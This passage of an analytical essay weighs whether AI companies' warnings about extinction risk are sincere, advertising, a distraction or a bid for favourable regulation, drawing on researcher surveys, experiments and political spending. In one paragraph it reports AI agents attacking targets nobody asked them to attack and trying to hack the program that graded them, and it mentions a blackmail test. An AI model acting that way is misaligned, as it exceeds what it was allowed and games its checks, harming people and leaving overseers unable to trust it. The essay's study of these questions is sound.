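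Erickson argued that there was a conspiracy. He pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted, that the first three accounts to spread the posts belonged to people whose groups received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that Coxon had accepted a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. He also cited a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon, 76% of them foreign.

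These facts are weaker evidence than they look. People who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and groups that campaign about AI risk would be the first to share a warning about it. Most users of X live outside the United States, so a large foreign share is unremarkable without a comparison to other popular posts. Erickson also wrote that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. He dated Sacks's reply to the day before Amodei's essay appeared. At the end of the column, he disclosed that Claude had written almost all of it.

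The critics make at least three accusations, each of which would leave different evidence if true: that warnings advertise the product, that they distract from harm AI already does, and that they help companies obtain favourable rules.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Customers who hear that an AI system might be powerful enough to kill everyone may conclude that it can easily do routine office work. If companies issue warnings mainly to impress customers, we should expect their leaders to have become worried after they had something to sell, and experts with nothing to sell to be less worried. We should also expect the warnings to make the product look good and to appeal to investors.

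The blogger Scott Alexander tested the first two predictions in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He found a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with others who were worried about it. Amodei did not yet work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate, which is close to what he proposed nine years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on the problem to 2016 and links to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Sam Altman also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a blog post in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

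This is good evidence that the leaders didn't invent their fears to sell AI. It is weaker evidence about the motive for any particular announcement, because a person can hold a belief for years and still choose to publicise it when that is profitable.

As evidence of expert opinion, Alexander cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander also lists people who gave up jobs at AI companies to warn the public, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have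 cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked there. His figures don't quite establish this, because he doesn't compare the two groups' answers. He also picked most of the people on his list because they were worried. But the survey shows that the fear is common among researchers who have no AI company to promote, which is enough to refute the idea that companies made it up.

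The content of the warnings is also hard to explain as advertising. OpenAI's 2019 warning that GPT-2 wrote too well did flatter the product, but in 2026 Amodei described agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them, and he admitted to similar though less severe incidents at Anthropic. This would not reassure a business deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its computers, and neither would the blackmail test or Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan.

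Markets fell after the companies endorsed a slowdown, which also contradicts the theory. According to Erickson, Anthropic was expected to list the public backlash against AI as a risk in its filing for the share sale. However, a one-day market fall has many causes, and this one affected far more companies than the AI developers. Alarm could still help Anthropic compete with OpenAI for cautious customers and idealistic staff while hurting the industry as a whole.

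### Why surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree

Another large survey appears to contradict the one Alexander cites. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| Respondents | 1,580 researchers with papers at major AI conferences | 4,260 authors of recent papers on AI |
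| What they answered | How likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | More than half said at least 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding politics with fake news. In the first survey, all 100 would count as giving extinction at least a 10% chance. In the second, which asked for only one main worry, all 100 might name fake news, and none would count as worried about extinction.

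On the other hand, a researcher who really believed in a 10% chance of extinction, and weighed dangers by severity as well as likelihood, should probably name extinction first. Few did, which suggests that many give a probability when asked but otherwise think little about the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the forecasting surveys on similar grounds. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

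Some evidence suggests that the probabilities are rough. In the 2023 edition of the forecasting survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the median answer was 5% among those asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in general, and 10% among those asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI. An outcome can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all, so the wording must have influenced the answers.

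The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 written answers. They put "alignment and control" (4.0%), disempowerment (1.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives 10.0%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category, which is close to the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category. But combining categories would enlarge the others too, and malicious use and misuse together make up about a fifth of the answers. Misinformation, which was part of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, came third at 8.8%.

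The written answers therefore better reflect what occupies researchers day to day, while the probabilities better reflect what they won't rule out. Neither sample is fully representative. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and had a response rate of 7.6%. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers in companies with those elsewhere, which is relevant to the charge that company warnings are advertising. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). So working for a company does not seem to make researchers more alarmist, although the survey covered all kinds of firms, not just the few that issue the warnings.

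Believing that strong AI is inevitable made a bigger difference. Among researchers who believed this, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The mixture of fear and enthusiasm that makes people suspicious of Amodei therefore also exists among researchers who aren't selling anything, although the survey doesn't show how often one person feels both.

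### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of this kind argue that every newspaper column about extinction takes space from coverage of discrimination, plagiarism or water use, and that this benefits the companies already responsible for those harms. If so, people who read about catastrophe should become less worried about the problems AI causes now.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or headlines about its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about different risks.

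The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People in every group were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments measured opinions just after participants had read a few headlines. Distraction might work more slowly, or affect institutions instead of readers. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, legislatures have limited time and editors have limited space on the front page. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on legislators, but editors had not let extinction crowd out other harms in the articles that Allaham and colleagues analysed.

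The warnings don't seem to have distracted the public from AI's present harms in autumn 2026 either. In October, a month after Coxon's posts, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week that September than in the whole previous year. The warnings may have drawn attention to AI in general, including its present harms, although one poll can't show which harms people had in mind.

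Extinction would also be an odd choice of distraction, because it does little to move people. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised study of 3,467 British adults who read about various AI harms. Extinction did worst at making them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. According to the post, a London protest about extinction in February 2026 drew around 300 people, which organisers called a major step forward, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

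### Do the warnings help companies get favourable rules?

The charge of regulatory capture has more support, because a rule can favour the company that proposes it, whatever the company's motive. If companies are seeking an advantage, we would expect them to ask for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves and avoid the rules that would cost them most.

Parts of Amodei's essay match this. He wants Congress to require transparency and outside audits, and the cost of an audit is largely fixed. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 25% at one with $20 million. Erickson complains that Amodei doesn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and could cost Anthropic a great deal.

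The effect on small companies depends on whom a rule covers. Erickson warns that Anthropic could pass an approval process based on model size but start-ups could not. But lawmakers can also use size to exempt small developers, as California did when it applied SB 53 only to large ones. A company that is large enough to be covered but still trying to catch up has the most to lose from such a rule, which is why Erickson thinks Meta is the most exposed.

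Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, and he says openly that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If Anthropic were four months ahead of a rival, it would lose that lead by stopping alone for four months, but keep it if the law made both companies stop. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have pointed out that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' position in this way.

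A company that cared only about profit would therefore prefer a binding limit to a pause of its own, and so would one that cared only about safety, because a lone pause could hand the lead to a less careful developer. Amodei's request for coordination fits both motives, so we can't infer from it which one he has. We can't infer it from his wish to have the U.S. government mediate the talks either, because competitors who agree among themselves to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law even if their aim is safety.

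Sacrifices that companies make when their rivals don't have to are more informative. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models may have been expensive, though outsiders can't easily judge how much work it stopped. Anthropic gave up some secrecy by promising to admit evaluators. But it also removed its pledge to halt development, which is evidence on the other side because the pledge could have forced Anthropic to stop when nobody else had to.

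Liability, which Sacks prefers, deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay, and it takes effect after the harm has happened. It suits a chatbot that gives one customer dangerous advice better than it suits the attack Amodei fears, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or an accident that leaves nobody to sue. A government can also use both liability and direct regulation. The European Union already regulates AI directly, and from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people will not have to prove negligence.

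### A sincere warning can still pay

Alexander's evidence is strongest on sincerity, but Baker's criticism doesn't depend on insincerity. Baker thought that Amodei meant what he wrote and would also profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors. The Baptists' sincerity didn't reduce the bootleggers' profits. An AI company may be in both positions at once.

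Sincerity therefore doesn't show that a proposed rule is good, since a sincere person can be wrong about the danger or the remedy. A rule can also be good even if its supporters would profit from it. Seat belt makers would profit from a law requiring seat belts, but the law would still save lives.

A better test is whether the rule would make sense if someone with nothing to gain had proposed it. For embedded evaluators, the answer depends largely on who controls them. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the U.S. National Security Agency, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in favour of disclosure and a common fund for evaluators. He also wants Congress to authorise a body that can set and enforce standards. His proposals would keep the part of Amodei's plan that addresses the danger and reduce Karpf's main concern, the companies' control over it.

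### Who paid for the backlash

People who attacked the warnings often had their own interests. Tyler Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 X posts and identify dozens of accounts that criticised safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that liability law is enough. Posts of all nine kinds increased sharply immediately after Coxon's resignation.

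Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. These organizations included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which promote AI in American elections, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

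Johnston's method can show that these accounts were active, but not that anyone coordinated them. Criticism would be expected to rise suddenly after a viral resignation and a widely read essay, even if every critic acted alone. He also searched for the attacks first and then looked at who was making them, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. He sympathises with the people under attack but acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too. He names critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype.

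One example of the attacks is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship. The foundation compares safety organisations to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. Its case against METR includes the chief executive's support for open borders. That support has no bearing on whether METR measures AI models accurately, though it may matter to readers who worry about METR's politics.

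Both sides of the dispute gave money to political groups. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterm elections of November 2026. The donors include Anthropic as well as opponents of regulation, so the total does not measure the backlash alone.

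| Group | Position | Money | Known backers or leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most AI regulation | Over $100m at its launch in 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Innovation Council Action | For the Trump administration's AI agenda | A planned campaign of $100m | A former White House aide leads it |
| Public First Action | For AI safeguards | $80m raised by June 2026 | Anthropic gave $20m |

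The figures come from Hashim and Irwin, Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Brockman's donation is hard to reconcile with the view that the AI companies are running a single campaign for regulation. OpenAI's chief executive endorsed pacing while its president was a major donor to a group that opposes regulation. Anthropic's $20 million is easier to reconcile with the charge of capture, since the company was paying to elect politicians who favoured the kind of rules it had proposed. But a company that sincerely wanted those rules would do the same.

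Sacks has a closer connection to the dispute than his government post suggests. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. This doesn't make his argument about cartels wrong, any more than Anthropic's share sale makes Amodei's argument about swarms wrong. Voters can look up what Anthropic gave to Public First Action, but Innovation Council Action doesn't have to name its donors, and its leader doesn't plan to, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*.
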